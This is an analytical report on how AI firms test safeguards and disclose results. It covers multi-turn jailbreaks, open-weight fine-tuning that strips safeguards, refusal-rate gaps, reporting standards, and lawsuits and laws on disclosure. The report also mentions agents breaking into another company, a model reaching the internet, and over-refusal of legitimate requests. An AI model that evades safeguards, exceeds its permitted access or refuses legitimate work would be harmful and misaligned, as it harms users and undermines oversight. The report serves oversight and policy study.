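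Anthropic changed one of Fable 5's restrictions within 48 hours of release. It had planned to weaken the model's help with developing rival frontier models, in a narrow set of cases, without telling the user. After an angry reaction, it switched to openly passing such requests to the older Opus 4.8, so any description of the safeguard from release day was out of date within the week. The change was right because users deserve to know when they are getting a worse answer. But a visible block also shows an attacker what the classifier catches, and the company may have to block more widely to make up for that.

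Some changes make a product safer. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring, and they probably had. How much this helps depends on the kind of weakness. According to Wang and colleagues, single-message jailbreaks tend to be isolated faults that companies can fix quickly. Longer conversations give an attacker more opportunities, and models trained to resist single-message attacks have remained highly vulnerable to attacks spread over several messages. A patch may therefore block the exact conversation GAO had but not a new attempt by another investigator who spends 12 hours on the problem.

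Google correctly replied that GAO had tested earlier models. But if six months of updates make an outside test obsolete, they also make the companies' own safeguard evaluations in their system cards obsolete. To know whether the updates have strengthened or weakened protection overall, companies would need to repeat those evaluations on the live product, with new attacks each time.

### Testing the whole product

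Most of OpenAI's refusal rates for Astra measure the model without the product's other protections. GAO attacked complete products through ordinary accounts, which is closer to what premise 4 is about. It also saw that one account ban came after the harmful answer, which a refusal rate wouldn't show.

Wang and colleagues, who work at the data and testing company Scale AI, argue that researchers should do much more of this, starting from the rules for a particular product and a realistic account of who would attack it, with what skills, how much money and how many tries. Much academic work lets attackers query a model endlessly without disguising their intentions, though a real company might ban them by the tenth message. With open-weight models, testers often assume, also unrealistically, that attackers will leave the model as it is. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model slightly,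 which is usually enough to remove its safeguards. The same laboratory result can therefore overstate the risk from a closed product and understate the risk from an open one.

For a product built into office software, Wang and colleagues suggest that some testers act as ordinary employees while others play an intruder who has got into the company's workspace. They also recommend testing each safeguard separately as well as together. Suppose a model's refusals and a classifier each miss 10% of harmful requests. Together they miss 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10% if they miss the same requests. The company could find out which is true by testing the whole product, but it would need separate tests to learn which layer to fix.

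Product tests are slow and take a lot of skilled labour, and their results go out of date when the product changes. For agents, somebody also has to build convincing websites, inboxes and files for the model to work with, which Wang and colleagues describe as a huge engineering effort. Model-level tests are cheaper and a company can run them every night, so it would be a mistake to give them up.

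GAO's test would be much more informative with more testers. Suppose 40 people with different levels of skill each got a paid account, 12 hours and a harmless task that the product's safeguards treat as dangerous. If ten succeeded, the organisers could estimate the success rate at 25%, though imprecisely, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 41%. They could also compare beginners with experts and record how often the company noticed testers before they succeeded. Such a test would cost very little compared with training a frontier model.

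### What a refusal achieves when another model will answer

A closed model can have excellent safeguards and still prevent little harm if attackers can use a less protected model instead. In September 2026 Scale AI sent six models 1,849 human-written cybersecurity prompts, covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. An AI judge counted a response as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model produced a violation on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best were under 1%.

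Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, so it benefits from showing that models differ and that the differences need measuring. That interest doesn't justify dismissing a gap as large as 44% to 1%, but the test's design gives better reasons for caution. Each prompt was a single message, although Oathout and colleagues advise companies to test models as coding agents, the way attackers use them, and to have cybersecurity experts judge the results. The percentages also measure willingness rather than skill, so an open model that writes an exploit that doesn't work scores worse than a closed model that could write a working one but refuses.

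The closed models' failure rates range from 1% to 16%, or from about 18 prompts to nearly 300 on this test. Because failures add up over repeated attempts, a model near the top of that range may be only a modest obstacle to someone who keeps rephrasing. The real gap between open and closed models is probably wider than the gap in their scores, since a determined attacker can retrain the open model and raise its 44% failure rate much further.

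Oathout and colleagues conclude that refusing to explain to a developer how a port scanner (a program that looks for ways into a network) works protects no one. The developer loses help, and the attacker turns to a more permissive model. They are right about requests like this, and their scoring method follows from that conclusion. Graders first rate how harmful the request is, without looking at the answer, and then how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm. Scale treats a working scanner as a medium-severity finding if the user asked for it to check his own code, and as a critical one if he named a victim. A model also fails if it refuses a legitimate request.

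The argument doesn't apply to everything a closed model can do. A closed model's safeguards matter most for work that open models cannot yet do, such as Astra's break-in to a well-protected browser. If an open model catches up six months later, the safeguards have given defenders six months to find and fix the same flaws. A company that cites them as a permanent barrier is claiming too much.

For easier tasks, the benefit of safeguards depends on how many blocked users switch to another model. If a closed chatbot refuses 100 would-be attackers and 70 of them switch to an open model that works equally well for them, the safeguards have stopped 30. They have also led the other 70 to use a model where no company can read their conversations, ban them or alert the police. This is a reason to monitor some suspicious users for a while before blocking them, but not when the next answer might complete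 a bomb plan.

In attacks this autumn, the NCSC found attackers using illegally resold access to commercial models as well as cheap open models. This suggests that attackers still lose something by switching to open models, since few criminals would pay for commercial ones if the open models did every job equally well.

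## What companies publish about their tests and what they leave out

GAO could attack four chatbots from outside, but that told it nothing about how the companies had tested them. Anyone who wants to check the whole argument for release depends on what the company publishes, and would need at least seven things:

- results with and without safeguards
- the size of each test and the uncertainty in its result
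- how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities
- how well people do on the same test
- the result that would have changed the decision
- the testers' access to the model, and any reason they had to please the company
- misuse that the company found after release

### Results with and without safeguards

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argues in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should report how a model performs both before and after they add safeguards. Results without safeguards show what someone could get from the model by stealing its weights or successfully jailbreaking it, while results with safeguards show what an ordinary user could get.

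FAR.AI illustrated this with four models that were current in early 2025. It had no access to versions without safeguards, so it measured the models' knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. It then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests the model complied with |
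|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

Knowledge scores or compliance rates alone can hide differences between models. o1 and GPT-4o had similar knowledge scores, but GPT-4o was far more willing to help. o1 complied about as often as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but would know much more chemistry if jailbroken. At the time, OpenAI reported both kinds of result for o1. Anthropic reported only abilities, using model versions that refused less, and Google reported only results with safeguards on. DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1.

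For some tests, such as writing exploits, OpenAI's card for Astra gives figures for both the model alone and the finished product. Its jailbreak refusal rates cover only the model. OpenAI also says that production safeguards make jailbreaks "much more difficult", but it gives no refusal rate for the finished product.

### Three biology reports and a checklist

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts, some from frontier AI companies, in developing *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Its 28 criteria cover most of the list above, including the number of questions and the conditions that would prove a conclusion wrong.

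In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who helped write the standard, applied it to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they tallied, 16 were at least partly met by at least one company on at least one test, eight of them fully. The counts for individual tests were much lower. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19.

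None of the companies met the other seven criteria. They gave no example questions, did not fully explain how they had drawn out the model's abilities, and did not say what result would have overturned their conclusions, which was also Stein-Perlman's complaint.

These scores probably make the industry's reporting look better than it is, because Reed and colleagues picked three of the most detailed reports available. But the scores may also be unfair to the companies, which wrote the reports before the standard existed. Reed and colleagues may have graded strictly because the checklist was their own, though two analysts scored most tests independently and the companies could object before publication.

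A small omission can change how a result looks. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology test in which the model picks a single right answer. When SecureBio, which created the test, asked both models to pick every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI did state which version it had used, and SecureBio recommended the harder one only later, so this was hardly concealment. But readers could not tell from OpenAI's report that the easier version might have hidden an improvement.

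Reed and colleagues also added the human scores missing from Google DeepMind's report, and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. The experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favours the model. OpenAI and Anthropic published human scores but left out the confidence intervals that Google DeepMind gave for the virology test, so each company could evidently have published both.

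Anthropic's report on Claude 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example question, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project. The small number of questions also makes the results imprecise, since a score of about 50% would have a 95% margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

Current system cards would do better on parts of this checklist, since OpenAI and Anthropic now publish some human baselines and some scores that would cause concern. Companies can also describe a test set-up in some detail. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists a system card that names the tools the model had for its hacking tests, including a terminal, a code editor and standard break-in software.

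Readers have trouble following a model's scores over time. OpenAI warns that the scores it reports for earlier models may come from later versions of those models, so they can differ from the scores it published at launch.

A comparison like the one Reed and colleagues published in October 2025 also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI had released GPT-5 before it appeared. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a more durable approach, in which software assembles a standard summary from existing public sources and continuously monitors how much companies disclose. It uses a permissive format rather than a strict checklist, which makes it easier to cover many models but gives companies less reason to disclose what is missing.

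### Who ran the tests, and on what terms

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, looked at the conditions around a test as well as its technical details. They scored 20 evaluation reports, published between 2023 and 2025 by companies and outside testers, on nine components, giving 2 for thorough coverage, 1 for minimal coverage and 0 for none. The average score was 0.86 out of 2.

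| Component | What readers need to know | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | What could make the findings wrong | 1.30 |
| Scope | What the testers tested, and why | 1.25 |
| Procedure | How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Justifications | Why they chose these methods | 1.10 |
| Review | Who checked the work, and how to report errors | 1.10 |
| Testers | Their expertise and background | 0.75 |
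| Assumptions | How the test relates to the real world | 0.56 |
| Access | What the testers could see and use, and for how long | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How the company chose and paid the testers | 0.15 |

The last row means that 17 of the 20 reports contained nothing about how the testers were selected or paid. The scores measure only reporting, so a company that discloses that nobody reviewed its test can get full marks for review. A low score therefore doesn't show that a test was biased. But a failed attack by a team with two days and no view of the model's reasoning is much weaker evidence of safety than the same failure by a team with two months and full access. Readers of most of these reports couldn't tell which kind of test the company had run.

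On access, the Astra card is a clear improvement, because OpenAI chose to disclose how little time Apollo Research had and to include Apollo's doubts about its own results.

Even an unpaid tester can have a conflict of interest, because testing a closed model before release requires the company's permission, and the tester will want permission again next time. METR, a research group that evaluates models' ability to act autonomously, accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it access and free use of their models. It carried out 12 of the 15 evaluations on its website in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, whose weights anyone can download.

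There is no sign that this has softened METR's findings. METR also labels each evaluation as a partnership or as having no company involvement, which takes little effort and lets readers judge for themselves. SecureBio goes further by publishing its own report or statement alongside the company's, where it considers public disclosure appropriate, to keep its findings from being taken out of context. It also publishes errata when it finds a mistake or changes its mind.

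### Corrections, and what happens after release

OpenAI keeps a change log at the top of the Astra card, with six entries for the first 26 days after release. On September 9, it added a warning against reading too much into an absence of failures. It also clarified which behaviour tests it had built after Astra's training and how the decoy test related to that training.

This clarification matters because Astra never attacked the decoy, and a perfect score would mean little if OpenAI had trained the model on similar decoys. OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to target this test, though its training did penalise cheating in general. That makes the result more convincing, but the warning and the clarification appeared after most of the card's eventual readers had presumably already read it.

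On September 22, OpenAI corrected the misconfigured health tests, which don't bear directly on misuse. Its notice didn't give the old scores or describe the mistake, so anyone who hadn't saved the earlier version can't tell whether the error had made Astra look better or worse. Printing the old scores next to the new ones would solve this.

A company that never corrects a long technical report probably isn't looking for mistakes, so it would be unfair to treat corrections as a sign of carelessness. A similar error in a test of dangerous abilities would be more serious. A wrong setting that lowers a model's score on a hacking test makes the model look safer, and a company in a hurry to release it has little reason to question the result. Outsiders are more likely to catch such an error if they know enough about the set-up to repeat the test.

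None of the six entries concerns misuse. OpenAI describes banned accounts in separate threat reports, but readers can't connect a case there with a test score unless they know which model the account used and whether the model's safeguards triggered. Of the reporting standards, STREAM has no criteria for misuse after release, and audit cards address it only indirectly, by covering whether the testers will repeat a test and what would make it obsolete. OpenAI's comparison of forecast and actual rates of harmful content for GPT-5.4 is a better example, because readers could check the predictions against what happened.

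### An insider's objection

David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches, explained in *The Atlantic* on October 3, 2026, why he had resigned. He had spent three and a half years at the company and helped draft its Preparedness Framework, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough".

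He mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports his argument that failures are inevitable under this approach and that the stakes rise as models improve. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster.

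An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. The company also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, adds that OpenAI had shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra that same week after the model failed the company's own safety tests.

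The shelved launch is good evidence for OpenAI's side, because the company stopped a model after a failed test rather than subjecting the public to trial and error. The pauses in training are weaker evidence, because OpenAI began them after its agents had broken into another company or its model had reached the internet, which is the pattern Robinson objected to.

Robinson's published criticism is about the company's level of care, and he could hold that view even if every number in his 12 reports was right, because an accurate report can describe rushed work. Two STREAM criteria call for companies to report how long they had to interpret the results before deployment and whether anyone notably disagreed about what the results meant. If companies routinely reported both in their system cards, readers would have a better idea of whether Robinson was alone in his view or whether colleagues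 who stayed shared it.

### Reasons for keeping results private

Some of what companies leave out could be dangerous to publish. A question from a biological weapons test, printed with a good answer, might reveal part of a recipe. Reed and colleagues suggest blanking out the dangerous words, as OpenAI has done before. Companies also worry that published questions will end up in training data and spoil the test, but a single example is enough to show readers what kind of test it is. STREAM still gives credit when a company says it has withheld a detail as sensitive and an outside party vouches for it. These measures deal with most of the danger. The danger also explains little of what companies leave out, because publishing a margin of error or the number of times a company ran a test would not help anyone grow a virus.

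Weaknesses in safeguards are harder to publish. A company that redacts every passage about what its classifiers miss removes most of what a critic would want to examine. Confidential disclosure works better here because a regulator can read the whole argument and say publicly whether it is sound. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), for instance, is meant partly to help the EU's AI Office assess whether companies that rely on the code are complying with the law.

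The public then has to trust that the regulator had enough time and skill. The UK's AI Security Institute didn't finish all its tests of Astra. Reed and colleagues want more detail made public, partly because pre-release testing can be so rushed. A company could also publish a weakness after fixing it, when the information is much less useful to an attacker.

Trade secrecy is a reasonable excuse for withholding the exact prompts and software that get the most out of a model, but not for hiding how much effort the company made. OpenAI disclosed how much computing time went into part of its automated red-teaming of Astra, and competitors can't copy its methods from that. Saying how a company chose its testers and whether it paid them also seems unlikely to reveal a commercial secret. Staufer and colleagues also note that non-disclosure agreements can hinder independent review, though a regulator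 bound to secrecy could get around some of them.

Candour makes companies look worse, and this is the reason they are least likely to give for leaving details out. Suppose one company runs 10,000 attacks on its model and reports 20 successes, while a rival runs 100 and reports none. The rival gets the better headline, even though the first company can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, and the rival only that its own is below about 3%. In the audit-cards study, the reports on DeepSeek-R1 and an early Mistral model tied for last with an average of 0.22, and they gave critics very little to quote.

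Redaction can't prevent the embarrassment, because the result itself is embarrassing. Confidential disclosure can, but it also removes the public pressure to do better. Requiring every company to report the same set of results would help more. If those included the number of attacks as well as the number of successes, readers could see how limited the rival's test of 100 attempts was.

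## How test results are used in law, courts and public debate

A court case can make public an embarrassing test result that a company never meant to publish. In February 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, went on trial in New Mexico, accused of misleading the public about children's safety on its platforms. Damon McCoy, a New York University professor and one of the state's expert witnesses, cited a June 2025 Meta report on red-teaming a chatbot. The chatbot had failed 66.8% of the tests on child sexual exploitation, 63.6% on sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate, and 54.8% on suicide and self-harm.

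McCoy treated the figures as evidence of danger to children. Meta answered that these tests were the reason it had never launched the product. The two sides didn't really disagree about the numbers. A chatbot that fails two-thirds of the tests on child sexual exploitation is plainly unfit for teenagers, and Meta apparently agreed. But an unreleased product didn't harm any teenager in New Mexico, and its failure rates are weak evidence about Meta's released chatbots unless those had the same model and safeguards. The rates are also a poor guide to ordinary conversations, because red-teamers wrote the prompts to cause trouble.

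Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) first ran under a headline that didn't say the chatbot was unreleased. A page from McCoy's university, NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, still uses that earlier headline and gives a violation rate of up to 67% without mentioning that the chatbot was unreleased. A parent who saw only the earlier headline would reasonably conclude that children were already using the chatbot that failed.

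### What the jury and the judge relied on

In March the jury found that Meta had violated New Mexico's consumer protection law 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, or $375 million. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial* (2026) reports that the state's lawyers had asked for about $2 billion. They estimated that there were 208,700 teenage users and sought the maximum penalty per user under each of two laws.

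Chatbots seem to have played a small part in the verdict. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety*, jurors considered whether Meta's executives had made misleading statements about safety and whether the company had hidden what it knew about users under 13, posts about teen suicide and its recommendation algorithms. *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026), published by the NYU Center for Cybersecurity, which McCoy co-directs, emphasises an undercover operation in which a fake profile of a 13-year-old girl attracted a flood of solicitations from abusers. Neither account mentions the chatbot tests. Some jurors may have had the 66.8% in mind, but it would be wrong to describe the $375 million as a penalty for failing a red-team test.

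An older internal test was much stronger evidence against Meta because it concerned a product that people were using. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), which Judge Bryan Biedscheid issued in August after a second phase of the trial, cites a 2019 Meta document. According to that document, 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers.

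Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, the legal term for something that unreasonably interferes with the rights of the general public. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million towards repairing the harm, bringing the total to $942 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). Only a few of the ruling's 201 numbered paragraphs concern chatbots, and those don't cite the failure rates. The judge relied instead on an expert in online child exploitation and on an inconsistency in Meta's defence. The company had argued at length that teenagers get round its safety tools, yet said it was surprised that they didn't use its chatbots as instructed. Biedscheid found it "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected" that people would use chatbots maliciously or mischievously.

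A New Mexico judge ordered Meta to keep under-18s in the state out of romantic or sexualised conversations with its chatbots, and to stop adults from simulating such conversations with a minor. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* notes that the ruling applies only within the state and that Meta plans to appeal. The ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but if other judges reason the same way, a company will find it hard to defend itself by saying that a user broke the rules. It will need to show that it expected some users to break them and tested for that.

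New Mexico has since brought another case about AI and children, accusing Musk, xAI and SpaceX of violating consumer protection law because Grok allegedly generated sexualised images of children (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*). Because Grok has been released, the state can point to the images themselves and has less need of internal tests.

### Why bad results could lead to less testing

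According to Meta, its chatbot test served the purpose of a pre-release test, because it found a fault and the company held the product back. If such results lead to damaging headlines and hostile expert testimony, other companies may decide to test less or write less down. But if the law keeps the results secret, the public can't judge whether companies act on them.

Test results can help plaintiffs show what a company knew. New Mexico's nuisance statute, for example, applies only to someone who acted "knowingly", and internal documents are often the best proof of that. Lawmakers want these documents too. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), US Senator Hawley demanded red-team reports, risk registers, incident logs and anything prepared for senior leaders about the risks to minors. The same documents may also be useful to many plaintiffs at once.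 KSL NewsRadio reports that more than 40 states and 1,300 school districts have filed public nuisance suits against social media companies.

Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a one-in-five chance of finding a serious fault. If an undetected fault would cost the company $50 million, the test saves $10 million on average. Now suppose opponents in other lawsuits would use a bad result to show that the company is careless, which would cost it another $60 million. That adds $12 million to the expected cost of testing, and the company is better off not testing. The cost in other lawsuits has to be very high to outweigh the savings, so most companies will probably keep testing.

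It is hard to check whether companies have cut back on testing, because a test that is never run leaves no record. They seem more likely to keep testing but record less, since engineers need the results. Engineers can discuss the findings in a meeting, or the company can put its lawyers in charge of the tests and claim that the findings are confidential legal advice. This would be bad for safety as well as for plaintiffs. In the Hugging Face incident, an early warning never reached the leaders who needed it, and such failures would become more common if staff were afraid to write things down.

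Other fields have had the same problem, and their remedies could be adapted to AI. The broadest is a privilege for "self-critical analysis", which would keep a company's frank internal reviews out of court. American courts have mostly been wary of it. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to protect a company's routine safety reviews from before an accident, reasoning that companies have plenty of other reasons to do such reviews, including avoiding lawsuits.

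Health care has a narrower rule, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. If a hospital sends its analysis of a mistake to a specialist safety organisation, in most cases nobody can use that analysis against the hospital in court. The patient's medical records remain available as evidence. An AI version might protect what engineers wrote about a failed test but not the prompts, the replies or the failure rates. This protection would encourage frank writing, but it wouldn't have helped Meta much, because the failure rates were the damaging part.

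US courts also generally refuse to treat a repair made after an injury as proof that the product was defective, because doing so could discourage repairs. A similar rule for testing could exclude a bad result if the company fixed the fault or withheld the product, and admit it if the company released the product without fixing the fault. Under that rule, the New Mexico jury would have heard about Instagram's recommendations to groomers but not about the unreleased chatbot, unless the state showed that a released one shared its faults. This seems the fairest of these remedies, although lawyers would argue at length about whether a fix was good enough.

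Another approach is to stop companies from avoiding liability by not testing. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2026) describes a bill that would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors. As introduced, the bill covered companies that knew of the risk and those that recklessly disregarded it, so refusing to test would be a poor defence.

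Outsiders can also run tests that a company would rather avoid, but the company might sue them or close their accounts. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to do either to researchers acting in good faith. A company's reluctance to test would then matter less, because it would no longer decide whether the test takes place.

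### What companies must disclose

California, New York and the European Union have laws that require companies to disclose information about the most advanced models, though much of it goes to officials and not to the public.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

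New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments have made it similar to the California law, but it gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

The EU AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. Under the EU's code of practice, companies send the AI Office a detailed report on each of these models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

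| Law | What officials receive | What the public can read | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Reports of critical safety incidents; summaries of the risk from models used inside the company | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments for new models | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | Much the same as in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
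| EU AI Act and code of practice | Full safety framework and model reports; serious incidents | Summaries, as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The penalties in the table can apply to misleading statements as well as missing reports, though the EU's rule concerns what a company tells the regulator. California lets companies redact trade secrets and dangerous details from what they publish, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years. That rule gives some protection against companies recording less, at least in documents the law requires.

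None of these laws would have made Meta's chatbot results public. Meta hadn't released the product, and SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law also limits which kinds of incident count, such as help with a chemical or biological weapon, a cyberattack by a model acting without human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The car-bomb plans that GAO got from two chatbots would probably not qualify, however many people the bomb might kill. SB 53 therefore concentrates on the rarest harms, for which a clean test result is the weakest evidence of safety, and leaves more common harms largely to other laws.

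Those other laws can cost a company much more. New Mexico's maximum penalty is 1/200th of California's, but the jury reached a total of $375 million because it was told to count the young people who had used the platforms without being properly informed of the risks. The penalty was about 0.025% of Meta's $1.5 trillion value. After the verdict, the company's shares rose 5% in early after-hours trading, the Philadelphia Inquirer reports.

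### Outside auditors and the bills before Congress

Federal testing of new models is voluntary, so companies could withdraw from it. Claims Journal (2026) reported in May that a Commerce Department centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but that no law had yet established the centre. A future administration could therefore close it.

On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

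This sequence is awkward because auditors need a standard to audit against. Biedscheid rejected New Mexico's request for a child safety monitor at Meta partly for this reason. He compared Meta to a polluting factory, where a monitor would normally measure known pollutants and check whether they were within satisfactory limits. The state wanted a monitor who would also choose the pollutants and set the limits. AI auditors who start work before the standards exist may adopt the rules of the company that pays them. A month's delay need not matter much if the standards are specific, but auditors will still have this problem in February if the standards only require "appropriate" controls.

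A company that misses the December deadline breaks its promise, but it may not be breaking the law. But if it announces an audit that never took place, it could be sued for deceiving its customers.

Members of Congress have proposed stronger oversight. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator might face the same difficulty as the auditors. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, so a company's leaders could not make that decision alone.

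The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would do the most to address the testing dilemma. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see bad results even if no one wrote them up. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Liability gives companies a strong reason to find faults before release, but also a reason not to record the ones they don't fix. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Congress has passed none of these proposals, and any bill still pending when the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

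### The California complaint

Statements about risk, like test results, can become evidence. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued five leading AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX), relying heavily on the companies' own warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* seeks a court order. The headline of a story linked by ABC News describes the groups' aim as freezing new models.

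The opening pages quote several leaders of AI companies. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance of things going very badly at about 25%. Elon Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". The plaintiffs accept these warnings as broadly correct and argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent the harm.

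The quotations are weak evidence about today's models. Altman's remark came seven years before ChatGPT, and Amodei's 25% is a guess about the future of AI, not a measurement of any Claude model. The incidents in the complaint are more persuasive. They include the Hugging Face attack, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, and a false report to the Philadelphia police. But these are cases of misbehaviour, so they provide little evidence about whether safeguards stop malicious users.

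The complaint also cites Anthropic's registration statement, a filing in which a company must describe its main risks before it sells shares to the American public. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund, Anthropic warned in its amended statement of November 10 that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic had called the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". These statements are compatible, because the first concerns how bad a disaster could be and the second how likely it is. But someone who read only the filing might think a disaster likely, and someone who read only that line of the card might not realise how large one could be.

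A company may also face more legal risk for understating a danger in what it tells shareholders than in what it tells the people who would be harmed. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a material error or omission in a registration statement even if the mistake was innocent. Lawyers therefore tend to list every danger they can think of, so a warning in such a document is weaker evidence that the company expects the danger to occur. SB 53, by contrast, excuses honest and reasonable mistakes about catastrophic risk.

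Alarming quotations will not be enough for the plaintiffs to win. California's Unfair Competition Law generally requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they object to, although an organisation can sometimes count what it spent in response. They must also persuade a judge to settle a question that many judges would leave to legislators. Biedscheid refused to restrict autoplay and infinite scroll partly because Meta was the only company before him, and restricting one company could damage it unfairly. Suing five developers partly meets that objection, but it leaves out Chinese developers and anyone who has already downloaded an open model.

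If the quotations help the plaintiffs win, executives will have a strong reason to stop talking about danger in public. The testing dilemma would then apply to forecasts as well as test results.

### Whether published tests deserve trust

Supporters of disclosure say that publishing tests earns trust. A letter to AI companies signed by Senator Katie Britt, which Alabama Political Reporter (2025) quoted in December, argued that disclosure lets outside evaluators assess a model's risks and helps governments and consumers make better-informed decisions. Disclosure does help in this way, since outsiders can't criticise a test they don't know about. But Meta published regular reports on violations of its rules, and these did little to help the company in a New Mexico court case. An expert witness testified that the reports measured how well Meta detected problems by its own methods, not how common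 the problems were. The judge found that the reports didn't adequately disclose the risks to young users, and that people on Meta's website and apps would have trouble finding the reports.

Such reports, like counts of banned accounts, leave out whatever the company fails to detect, so they can mislead readers even when the company is honest about its own data.

Others conclude that companies can't grade themselves. Chris Fall, who directs the federal testing centre, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Companies answer, with some justification, that their own staff know the models best and have more time and access than outsiders. Meta's chatbot report shows that a company can grade its own product harshly, but also that outsiders may never see the results unless a court case makes them public. The case for independent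 testing therefore rests less on competence than on who decides which results the public sees, so confidential government testing is only a partial answer.

A more cynical view is that alarming results are marketing or lobbying. When Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that Chinese spies had used Claude, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused people seeking "regulatory capture" of scaring the public with dubious studies so that open-source models would be regulated out of existence. Others took the disclosure at face value. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Senators Maggie Hassan and Joni Ernst asked the White House's national cyber director how the government had responded and whether he knew of similar incidents.

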